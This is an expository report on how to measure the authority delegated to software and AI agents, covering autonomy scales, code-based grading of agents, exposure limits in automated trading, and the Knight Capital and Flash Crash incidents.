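# How much decision authority software has been given, and how to measure it

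## What it means to give software authority

Computer programs place trades, pay insurance claims, steer cars and run commands on other computers, and in much of this work no person checks each act before it takes effect. In July 2012, in a post titled *Max Autonomy* on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user blogospheroid asked readers to estimate the most autonomy that anyone had granted to an algorithm, and the likely trend. Readers could measure autonomy in money, human lives, "processes", or the time it takes for a person to step in and say "This isn't right".

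These measures can rank the same systems differently. blogospheroid observed that a high-speed trading program has a lot of money at stake, while a drone might have lives at stake, but the post gives no way to compare the two. Its third case is a business process that takes in data from another system built on slightly different assumptions. The post cites the 2010 Flash Crash in the US stock market as an example of what can result.

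Blogospheroid asked the question to persuade people. Many people, blogospheroid thought, assume that humans counterbalance whatever software is released. Evidence to the contrary might change their minds, and it would be an easy way to explain the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). But a trading program that nobody watches is evidence about how firms deploy software, and poor evidence about how a far more capable system would behave. It can still remove the reassurance that somebody would notice. Even for that purpose, counting such programs requires more precise terms than "autonomy".

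### Authority, capability and automation

Delegated authority is the set of acts a system may carry out without a person deciding on each one. Capability is what the system is able to do, whether or not anyone lets it. A spelling checker and an autocorrect feature may use the same dictionary and find the same errors. The checker underlines a doubtful word and leaves the writer to decide whether to change it, while autocorrect replaces the word itself, sometimes without the writer noticing until the message has been sent. Both have the same capability, but only autocorrect has delegated authority, though very little.

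Plain automation is different because it leaves the machine no decisions that a person would otherwise have to make. A dishwasher washes and rinses by itself, but its owner has already chosen the load, the programme and the start time. The boundary is not sharp, since some dishwashers have a sensor that lengthens the cycle when the water is dirty. It doesn't need to be, because any measure would put the authority in such cases near zero.

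Recent work on AI agents, which are AI models with tools for actions such as running code or sending payments, distinguishes authority from capability in much the same way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a design decision that need not follow from capability. In the paper's running example, the agent gets the same question about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States each time, with the same model, tools and working environment, and only the user's role changes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) presents a governance framework in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine the level of autonomy it gets.

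People often measure software's capability and report the result as its authority. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well an agent performs, and these tests are insufficient alone. Capability and authority should often rise together, because people tend to delegate more to software as it improves. But for anyone interested in risk, the important cases are those where they don't. For example, a forty-line script with access to a company's bank account has more delegated authority than a highly capable chatbot that can only produce text.

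*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, meaning its freedom from supervision, from its agency, which depends on the tools it has. Delegated authority requires both. An unsupervised agent whose only tool looks up train times has very little authority, and so does an agent that has full access to a computer but must ask before every command.

The commenters on *Max Autonomy* were more interested in physical goods. One expected the big increase in algorithmic autonomy to come from automated delivery. The commenter noted that some factories can already run with the lights off, but workers typically still set up the parts and carry away the finished ones. The comment then traces a pizza's supply chain: a trucker brings hay to a farm, the farmer feeds the cows, the milk goes to a cheese maker, another trucker takes the cheese to a warehouse, and so on until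 somebody loads the pizza machine. People mostly move things from one automatic system to the next, so automating their work would join the separate systems into one.

By the definitions above, this conflates automating a task with removing a human check. A driver who hauls hay decides rather little, so replacing the driver is mostly plain automation. But the driver can also smell that the hay is mouldy and turn round. A person might notice a fault at each handover, even if noticing is nobody's job, so a firm that automates the handovers loses those checks without deciding to remove them. Blogospheroid's example of data passing between two mismatched systems is similar, except that no person was involved in the handover to begin with.

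### In, on and out of the loop

With a person *in the loop*, the system cannot act until that person approves the action. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop an action in time. A supervisor who has a stop button but learns of each action an hour after it became irreversible is therefore out of the loop.

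The usual way to keep a person in the loop with an AI agent is a permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve its next action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes an observer role, close to "on the loop", in which the agent runs by itself while a human monitors it. The "user" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* can be another agent, so an agent can have an attentive user but no human overseeing it. This report therefore uses "in", "on" and "out of the loop" to refer only to people.

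Requiring approval is a useful check only if the reviewer refuses the right things. The catch rate is the share of harmful acts put before a reviewer that the reviewer blocks. A clerk who sees four fraudulent claims and turns down three has a catch rate of 75 percent. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, and the software then has, in effect, the authority that formally belongs to the reviewer. The measure excludes harmful acts that never reach the reviewer, so losses can be large even when the catch rate is high.

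### Whether the authority is really the programmer's

One commenter doubted that "autonomy" was the right word for an algorithm, because the laws it follows come from its programmer. The real policy question, then, may be how much autonomy to give programmers. The commenter had noticed that programs frequently have access to data that their own programmers are not permitted to use. The commenter also suggested that people who feel calm about the programs might feel less calm on hearing that they were written by "the same kinds of people who programmed Outlook," and argued that anyone who would not want programmers making life-and-death decisions should not want them writing those decisions into code.

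Another commenter disagreed that what is true of the programmer must also be true of the code, arguing that independent review can make a program far more secure than any one of its reviewers would be. The commenter added that when nobody has a good procedure for deciding a kind of case, the problem is a lack of knowledge about the field, not a programming problem.

The objection is right that a program has only the authority that some person or organisation gave it, which is why this report uses the term *delegated* authority. Responsibility can stay with those who delegated it. But the objection is much weaker on who decides the individual case, because a rule written in advance also applies to cases its author never saw. A programmer who writes "refuse any claim made more than thirty days after purchase" has probably pictured a careless customer. If a claim comes from someone who spent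 those thirty days in hospital, the program still refuses it, without consulting the programmer, who may have left the firm years ago. If the program is a model that learned from examples, no programmer wrote the rule, and programmers may be unable to state it.

This is also separate from the problem of software with the wrong goal. In the comments, blogospheroid set aside systems that reach their goal by means their creators did not expect or want, calling that part of the overall concern but not the question of the post. That division seems sensible, because the thirty-day rule does what its author meant it to do, and the trouble in the hospital case is that nobody who could make an exception sees it.

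### A program that issues refunds

An invented example shows how differently the yardsticks can describe one modest piece of software. Suppose an online shop lets a program pay refunds.

- The program pays any request of up to $50 by itself, day and night. It normally pays 40 an hour, or 960 a day.
- Requests above $50 go to a clerk. There are about 40 of these a day. The clerks leave at five in the afternoon and return at nine the next morning.
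- The payment system can process at most 600 refunds an hour.
- If the program pays more than 100 refunds in an hour, an alarm calls a manager, who manages to shut the program down about two hours after the trouble began.
- Once a week an accountant compares the refunds with the goods that came back.

Suppose a bad update makes the program pay refunds at its full rate of 600 an hour. At $50 each, that is $30,000 an hour. The alarm goes off, and the manager stops the program after two hours, when the shop has lost $60,000.

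A fault that doesn't trigger the alarm can do more damage. Suppose the program starts paying 60 claims an hour for goods that nobody returned, on top of the usual 40. The total is exactly 100, so the alarm doesn't go off. The loss is 60 × $50 = $3,000 an hour, a tenth of the rate in the first case, but it can continue until the accountant's weekly check, up to 168 hours later, and reach $504,000.

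Exposure is the most the shop can lose before someone or something stops the program, so here it is roughly half a million dollars, not $60,000. It doesn't measure how likely that loss is. If the shop replaced its simple script with the best AI model on the market and kept the same limits, the program might make far fewer mistakes, but the exposure would stay the same.

Unattended run time and time to stop are easy to confuse. Unattended run time is how long a system works between human inputs in normal operation. For the refund program, the longest stretch is 16 hours, overnight. Time to stop is how long a fault runs before a person or a preset limit halts it. For this program, it is two hours for one fault and up to a week for the other, so it can be much shorter or much longer than the unattended run time. The clerks come in every morning to answer the large requests, but they have no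 reason to look at small refunds that the program has already paid.

| Yardstick | The refund program |
|---|---|
| Design | Acts alone up to $50; a clerk decides above that |
| Money, single act | $50 |
| Money, exposure | About $504,000 |
| Lives | None directly |
| Unattended run time | 16 hours at the longest |
| Time to stop | 2 hours for the fast fault, up to 168 for the quiet one |

A manager who wanted to reassure the shop's owners could correctly quote the $50, and a worried auditor could correctly quote the half million. Asking whether the program has a human in the loop doesn't help either, because the answer depends on the case. A person is in the loop for requests above $50, on the loop (supervising and able to step in) for a fast fault, and out of the loop for a quiet one.

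*Max Autonomy* focused on the maximum, which is only one way to summarize authority across many systems. The *peak* is the largest authority that any one system holds, the *total* is the sum over all systems, and the *share* is the fraction of all decisions that software takes alone. If a vendor sells the same refund program to a thousand such shops, the peak exposure is still $504,000, while the total is $504 million. How much that total matters depends on whether the copies fail together. Unrelated faults in separate shops would be a steady nuisance, but a faulty update that reached every shop on the same night would make the programs behave like a single system, and the peak would badly understate the amount at risk.

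The program's share depends on whether we count requests or dollars. In the invented shop, the program settles 960 of 1,000 requests a day, or 96 percent. But if the small refunds average $30 and the large ones $400, the program pays out $28,800 a day and the clerks, if they approve everything, pay out $16,000. The program's share of the dollars is then 64 percent.

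## Measuring by design: scales of autonomy

The refund program's rules show, before it pays any claims, that it decides claims of up to $50 alone and that a clerk decides larger ones. The half-million-dollar figure was harder to work out because it depends on a particular fault, an alarm that doesn't go off, and an accountant who checks once a week. Many human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, prefer to measure authority from the design, and some standards bodies have adopted this approach. On this view, authority depends on who decides and who can veto, and an inspector can find both there.

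There is a good case for measuring authority by a program's design. Losses depend partly on luck. If two shops run the same refund program and only one gets a bad update, their losses may differ even though both programs had the same permission to pay. Reading the design also lets a regulator refuse a permission before anyone uses it, without waiting for losses. And the owner controls the design. A shop can't choose how often its program will be wrong, but it can require a clerk to approve any refund above $50. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) adds that a measured level would help organisations settle who is accountable, and who is liable, when an AI agent causes harm.

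### The main scales

The best-known scale comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, for jobs such as searching and recovering objects. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the popular notion at the time was that a system was either automated or it wasn't, and the two researchers proposed their levels to counter it. In paraphrase, the ten levels are:

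1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
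7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all, so these levels differ in whether the person is told and who decides that.

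A single autonomy level can hide how much a person depends on the software. Suppose a program collects market prices, forecasts them and recommends a sale, and a trader then enters the order by hand. This is level 4, which sounds modest, but the trader may have little practical freedom to refuse, because everything they know about the market came from the program. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The trader's program would get high grades on the first two, a middling grade on the third and the lowest on the fourth. The paper offers this as "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

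Lists of levels also entered official guidance. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, includes one that runs from high to low. The most familiar list today is probably J3016, the scale for cars from the engineering standards body SAE International. Cihon and colleagues summarise its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with steering, and at level 2 it helps with both steering and acceleration. At level 3 it drives itself under certain conditions, with a person as the fallback. At level 4 it provides its own fallback, and at level 5 it can do so in any environment.

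A J3016 level therefore combines who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system may operate. A shuttle that circles one campus and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be at level 4, so the number means little without a description of the permitted area. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it intends the feature to work, which makes J3016 a clear case of measuring by design.

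*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*, who can edit the agent's plan, take over some tasks and seize control of the agent's work at any time. At L3 the user is a *consultant*, who can comment and request changes but may have no way to take control directly. At L4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. At L5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

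The paper also proposes that an outside body use the grades to issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and working environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent and an argument, backed by evidence, that it behaves at that level and no higher. The certificate would need renewing if the developer later added, for example, a tool for editing databases. This scheme would regulate agents by their design, and it works only if inspectors can assign the grades consistently.

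### One trading program, two grades

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company by the end of the day. A manager enters the order and the lowest acceptable price. A program then chooses when to sell, how many shares at a time and on which exchange. In version A, the program shows each completed sale on a trader's screen. If the price drops below the minimum, the program waits for it to recover. The trader can shut the program off but can't otherwise intervene.

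Version B has no screen, only a log that the trader can open. If the price drops below the minimum, the program asks the trader for permission to sell at the lower price. The trader has the same off-switch as before.

| | Sheridan and Verplank | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 7 (always reports afterwards) | L5 (user as observer) |
| Version B | 8 (reports only if asked), for ordinary sales | L4 (user as approver) |

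The 1978 scale ranks B above A, and the 2025 scale reverses the order. Near the top, a version's level on the older scale depends on what the person gets to know, while its level on the newer one depends on whether the agent ever has to ask. Version B also gets two grades on the older scale, because a sale below the minimum price requires approval, which puts it at level 5.

A bigger problem for both scales is that the two versions have the same delegated authority. Each may sell up to 500,000 shares before the close, at or above the minimum price, without a person deciding on each sale, and neither may sell below that price on its own. Both scales describe the person's involvement, which can change while the set of permitted acts stays the same. Reading the permissions themselves is a better way to determine delegated authority, and it is still a way of measuring by design, though it doesn't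 use a scale.

### How inspectors assign a grade

Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy by reading source code, without running the agents. They examined the code that connects a language model to its tools in applications that use AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Their method grades five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents' interactions are organised, how the system involves a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

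Much of this depends on particular settings, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`. If a developer sets it to "always", the agent asks for human input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it gets a command to stop, and with "never", it runs without waiting for a person. Another setting determines whether code that the agent writes runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that prevents the code from directly altering the machine it runs on. By default, the agent can still reach the internet from inside the container.

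Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest autonomy grade for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest grade for human involvement because their agents never consult the user. Five got the highest grade in all three of actions, environment and human involvement. The sample is small and consists of software for developers, and some of the ten are platforms where users build their own agents and choose the settings. Still, most of the developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings. Composio was an exception, since its code consistently overrode the default and ran agents' code outside the container. Whoever writes a popular framework's defaults may therefore set the autonomy of many agents.

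The paper measures agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Overall kappa was 0.64, which counts as substantial agreement. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. On this evidence, an inspector can tell who has to approve an agent's acts more reliably than what those acts could be. That is encouraging for the claim that a design reveals who can veto, but delegated authority is a set of acts, which the raters agreed on least.

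Even the grades for human involvement can be puzzling. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent requires a person, as a fallback or for the main input, and the sub-agents that execute the work run without one. Yet the raters put GraphRAG at the lower end of autonomy on this attribute and Dream Team at the higher end. The code may contain good reasons for the difference. The paper asks whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click, and says the answer might depend on which actions require approval.

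*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* objects that code inspection misses how the user and the agent interact, and proposes an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a threshold, it is graded L5. If it falls short, a standby user helps, at first only with approvals, then with advice, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's grade is therefore based on the least help it needs to reach the threshold.

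This test would identify an agent whose developer makes it wait for approval, because the agent would stall when left alone. But an agent with no such restriction can also fail when left alone because its model is weak. Replacing only the model with a better one could raise the agent's grade. The test therefore measures capability along with design, which the paper otherwise keeps separate. The result may be closer to autonomy as *Defining AI Agents* defines it, an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance.

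Outsiders can't read the code of most commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 widely used agents on the L1–L5 scale from public documents, websites and demonstrations, as of 31 December 2025, without running experiments on their behaviour. Seven authors filled in 45 fields of information for each product, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Since an agent had to reach at least L2 to be included, the index can't show how common lower levels are.

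Chat assistants mostly rated L1 to L3, while browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, rated L4 or L5. Products for building business agents had two sets of grades. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, is at L1 to L3 while an employee sets up an agent and at L5 once a change in the company's data can trigger that agent automatically. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without approval. The grade therefore depends partly on how the customer configures the product.

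At L5, the top of the scale, the user is supposed to have an emergency off-switch, but in the index Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a way to pause or stop the agent for only 20 of the 30 products. They single out four that run autonomously and have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. These products may have undocumented switches, but if one has no switch at all, nobody is on the loop, and the scale has no separate level for that case.

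### The case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that a system can be at several levels at once, because a person controls some of its functions while the computer controls others. For example, a survey drone may hold its own altitude while a technician picks every photograph. The board preferred to ask which functions belong to the person and which to the computer at each phase of a mission.

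In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) count the idea that autonomy has a single dimension among the myths. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. This is close to the distinction between capability and authority. They also argue that no machine or person is competent at every task in every situation, so calling a system "autonomous" is not very informative without naming the task and the circumstances.

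Staufer and colleagues found evidence for this objection when they used a scale. They graded ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4, and pointed out that a user can go from plain question-answering at L1 to actions on websites at L4 in the same chat window. Users may not realise which of their requests will have consequences outside the chat.

The defenders reasonably reply that levels can be assigned to smaller things. J3016 applies to a driving feature while it is in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in a car park. Parasuraman and colleagues had already split the work into four functions, and an autonomy certificate would state a maximum, which remains valid however much the agent's behaviour varies below it. These approaches seem to answer the objection about variation, but a product with ten functions and three modes could need thirty grades, and much of a scale's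 appeal was that it gave a single grade. On the complaint that levels don't tell engineers what to build, *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that the levels in the 1978 report were never intended to do so.

Some critics doubt that levels predict anything useful. Researchers had hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and aware of what was happening, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored various levels in a simulated control task. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and why design guidance still relies on a model "of questionable predictive value". This criticism matters a great deal for designing a control room but less for measuring authority,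 since a scale can predict operators' performance poorly and still describe correctly who decides.

The objection that the scales ignore stakes is harder to answer. The pension fund's program would be selling $2.5 million of stock if the shares cost $5 each and $250 million if they cost $500 each, but both scales would give it the same grade. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a single ladder of autonomy hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. It proposes three separate dimensions: the changes a system has permission to make, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly it affects the outside world. It adds that a laboratory system that can run only approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted access to a network and its passwords.

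*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also gives an example of how agents with different grades of autonomy can pose similar risks. An agent that can earn money by itself looks riskier than one that fails without help, but the difference is small if the only help the second needs is a simple approval from its user.

Defenders of the scales can answer that a grade was never meant to include the stakes. Parasuraman and colleagues list the costs of an action's consequences as a separate criterion, to weigh after automation's effects on the people who work with it. Keeping the level and the stakes separate is probably wise, because a combined figure, such as a level multiplied by an impact rating, can hide which of them is high. But then the grade for the pension fund's program also needs a second figure, the amount of money the program can lose, which no scale of levels provides.

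## Measuring by money: automated trading

Market regulators focus mostly on how much money a trading program can commit before someone or something stops it, which is their answer to the question that the scales of autonomy leave open. They give little attention to whether the trader is an "approver" or an "observer". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote its main rule on the subject, Rule 15c3-5, to make brokers "systematically limit" their financial exposure. The rule doesn't define authority, but it implies that a program that can spend $1 billion has far more of it than one that can spend at most $10,000, even if a trader watches every purchase the first program makes and the second spends freely.

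Measuring authority in dollars has several advantages. It lets people compare programs with completely different designs. A firm can enforce a money limit with a few lines of code, and an auditor can test whether the limit works. Nobody has to predict how often the program will go wrong, which is usually the hardest thing to know about software.

### The path of an order

An automated trade begins with a signal, such as a company's share price drifting away from that of a similar company. A program uses the signal to determine what to buy or sell. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, calls such a program an investment decision algorithm. An order execution algorithm, by contrast, determines how to place the orders after somebody has decided to trade. The pension fund's program in the previous section was an execution algorithm,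 because a manager had chosen the shares, the quantity and the lowest price.

Execution programs typically split one large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. The broker's software should then run pre-trade checks, comparing each order with preset limits on price, size and the firm's total commitments, and reject any order that breaks a limit. An order that passes goes to an exchange or another trading venue, which matches it with an order from the other side. The broker's systems then receive a report of the trade and update the firm's position.

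No person could approve each of these orders. According to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted Rule 15c3-5, a high-speed algorithm can place more than 1,000 orders a second, and brokers route orders in milliseconds or microseconds. If a reviewer needed five seconds per order, the firm would need 5,000 reviewers working at once. Every order would also reach the market five seconds late, and by then the price that prompted it would often have changed.

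People therefore review the program and its limits in advance. RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. Its testing rules exempt only programs whose orders people will carry out by hand. That exemption is a rare financial rule that depends on whether a person is in the loop.

### The exposure bound

The SEC's release gives the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

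The general version needs three quantities. Let *r* be the fastest rate at which a program can commit money, *T* the time to stop, and *L* a preset limit on the total it may commit. The program can't commit more than *r* × *T*, because it never exceeds the rate *r* and never runs for longer than *T*. If other software rejects any order that would take the total above *L*, the program can't commit more than *L* either. Both ceilings apply at once, so the lower one decides:

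exposure = the smaller of *L* and *r* × *T*

In the SEC's example, *r* is $6 million a second and *T* is 120 seconds. A limit of $50 million would stop the algorithm after about eight seconds and cap the exposure at that amount. A limit of $1 billion would make no difference, because the firm would notice the fault first. If a firm has a working $50 million limit, halving its reaction time to one minute would not reduce the exposure. The refund program in the first section had no limit on its total, so its exposure was $3,000 an hour multiplied by 168 hours. The same formula covers any program that can commit money, including an AI agent that makes payments.

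The formula treats all the money committed as lost. This is a safe assumption for shares a program buys, since a share price can't fall below zero. It fails for short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. If the price more than doubles in the meantime, the loss exceeds the value of the original sale.

The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Many firms limit a program's position, meaning what it holds at any one moment, but a program can lose a lot of money while holding little. Suppose a faulty program buys 100 shares at $10.01, sells them at $10.00, and repeats this 1,000 times a second. It loses $1 on each round trip, or $1,000 a second, which adds up to $2.7 million in 45 minutes. Its position never exceeds $1,001, so a position limit of $2,000 wouldn't stop it, but a limit on total purchases or accumulated losses would.

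*L* has to be high enough for the program's busiest legitimate day, or it will block normal business. A large broker's firm-wide limit will therefore be very large, and smaller limits on particular accounts or types of trade will take effect much sooner.

Even a well-chosen limit covers only what the program's owner can lose. Other traders may lose money because the program pushed prices up or down, and the formula excludes those losses. If the owner's losses exceed its capital, other firms may bear some of them.

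### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail how one of Knight's programs failed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The program was an order router named SMARS, which split parent orders into child orders and sent them to the market. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded, and the code stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was full if it ran.

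In July 2012 Knight added new code to SMARS so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

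On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

| | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Time the fault ran | About 45 minutes |
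| Customer orders involved | 212 |
| Orders sent to the market | Millions |
| Trades executed | Over 4 million, or about 1,500 a second |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Net position at the end | $3.5 billion bought, $3.15 billion sold short |
| Loss | Over $460 million, or about $10.2 million a minute |

The loss per minute is an average, and Knight didn't lose money at a steady rate. The total loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could close its unintended positions.

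The positions totaled $6.65 billion, so the router built them at about $148 million a minute, or roughly $2.5 million a second. That is less than half the rate in the SEC's example from two years earlier, but the SEC had imagined a two-minute delay, and Knight's lasted 45 minutes. The loss was only about 7 percent of the combined positions, because share prices rarely go to zero (or double) in a morning. The exposure bound is therefore a poor forecast of the loss from a fault. It is more useful for comparing systems, or for finding out which of its two ceilings actually limits the exposure.

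Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. At its average rate, the router would have reached that limit in less than a second. Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that entered orders, so nothing happened when the account exceeded it. The account held positions from several sources, so an automatic stop might also have blocked some legitimate trades, but that would have cost little compared with letting the unwanted orders continue.

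The staff therefore had to stop the router themselves. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw the account growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. The engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

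Knight's trades also affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. A full account of the harm would have to estimate the losses of the traders who got worse prices, which the $460 million excludes.

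### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

*Max Autonomy* cited the Flash Crash as an example of mismatched systems. The crash is a harder case for the money measure because the program at the centre of the official account worked as its owner had instructed. That account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

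On a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund group started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so selling it makes money when the index falls. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the group had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

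High-speed trading firms were among the first buyers. They don't usually hold positions for long, so they soon began selling as well, often to one another. This trading raised the program's sales target, which was based on volume. If other firms traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be about 900. If the same contracts then passed back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the target would be 1,800, although no new buyer had arrived. The rule assumed that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales, but part of that afternoon's volume came from firms reselling contracts they didn't want to keep.

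The E-mini lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The IFM (2011), a financial training institute, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange didn't execute any. The safeguard is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a given level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

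Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably worked mainly by giving other programs time to submit buy orders. It covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling as firms withdrew from the market, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

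The exposure bound is almost no use here. The program had a limit of 75,000 contracts and stayed within it. Since the sale was a hedge, it reduced the amount the fund group stood to lose if share prices fell. In the owner's accounts this was a cautious trade, and nearly all of the damage fell on other people.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were unconvinced by the official findings on the program's role in the crash. The CME had already told a Senate committee that its markets functioned properly that day. According to its written testimony (Duffy, 2010), 5.7 million of the main E-mini contracts traded that day, 1.6 million of them in the hour that included the crash. The program's 75,000 contracts were about 1.3 percent of the day's trading and 4.7 percent of that hour's. In 2015, US prosecutors also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with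 contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. The program's instruction could have been a bad one even if the program was not the only cause. But if several ordinary programs and one dishonest trader produced the crash together, nobody could have foreseen it from a single program's exposure.

### Limits on programs and limits on markets

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash. Its immediate target was "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any pre-trade checks. The broker could therefore be legally responsible for trades it didn't know about.

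The rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that look erroneous or that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a preset credit or capital threshold. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule ensures that the exposure bound has an *L* but doesn't limit its size. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, SEC staff said in 2014 that choosing the threshold takes "reasonable business judgment".

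*Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, which Knight commissioned but whose authors kept editorial control, supported the SEC's proposed rule and warned about brokers with too little capital and weak real-time controls. Knight's compliance staff began reviewing its systems before the July 2011 compliance deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A firm can therefore have a written limit, a rule requiring that limit to work, and a signed certificate without having anything that actually limits its exposure.

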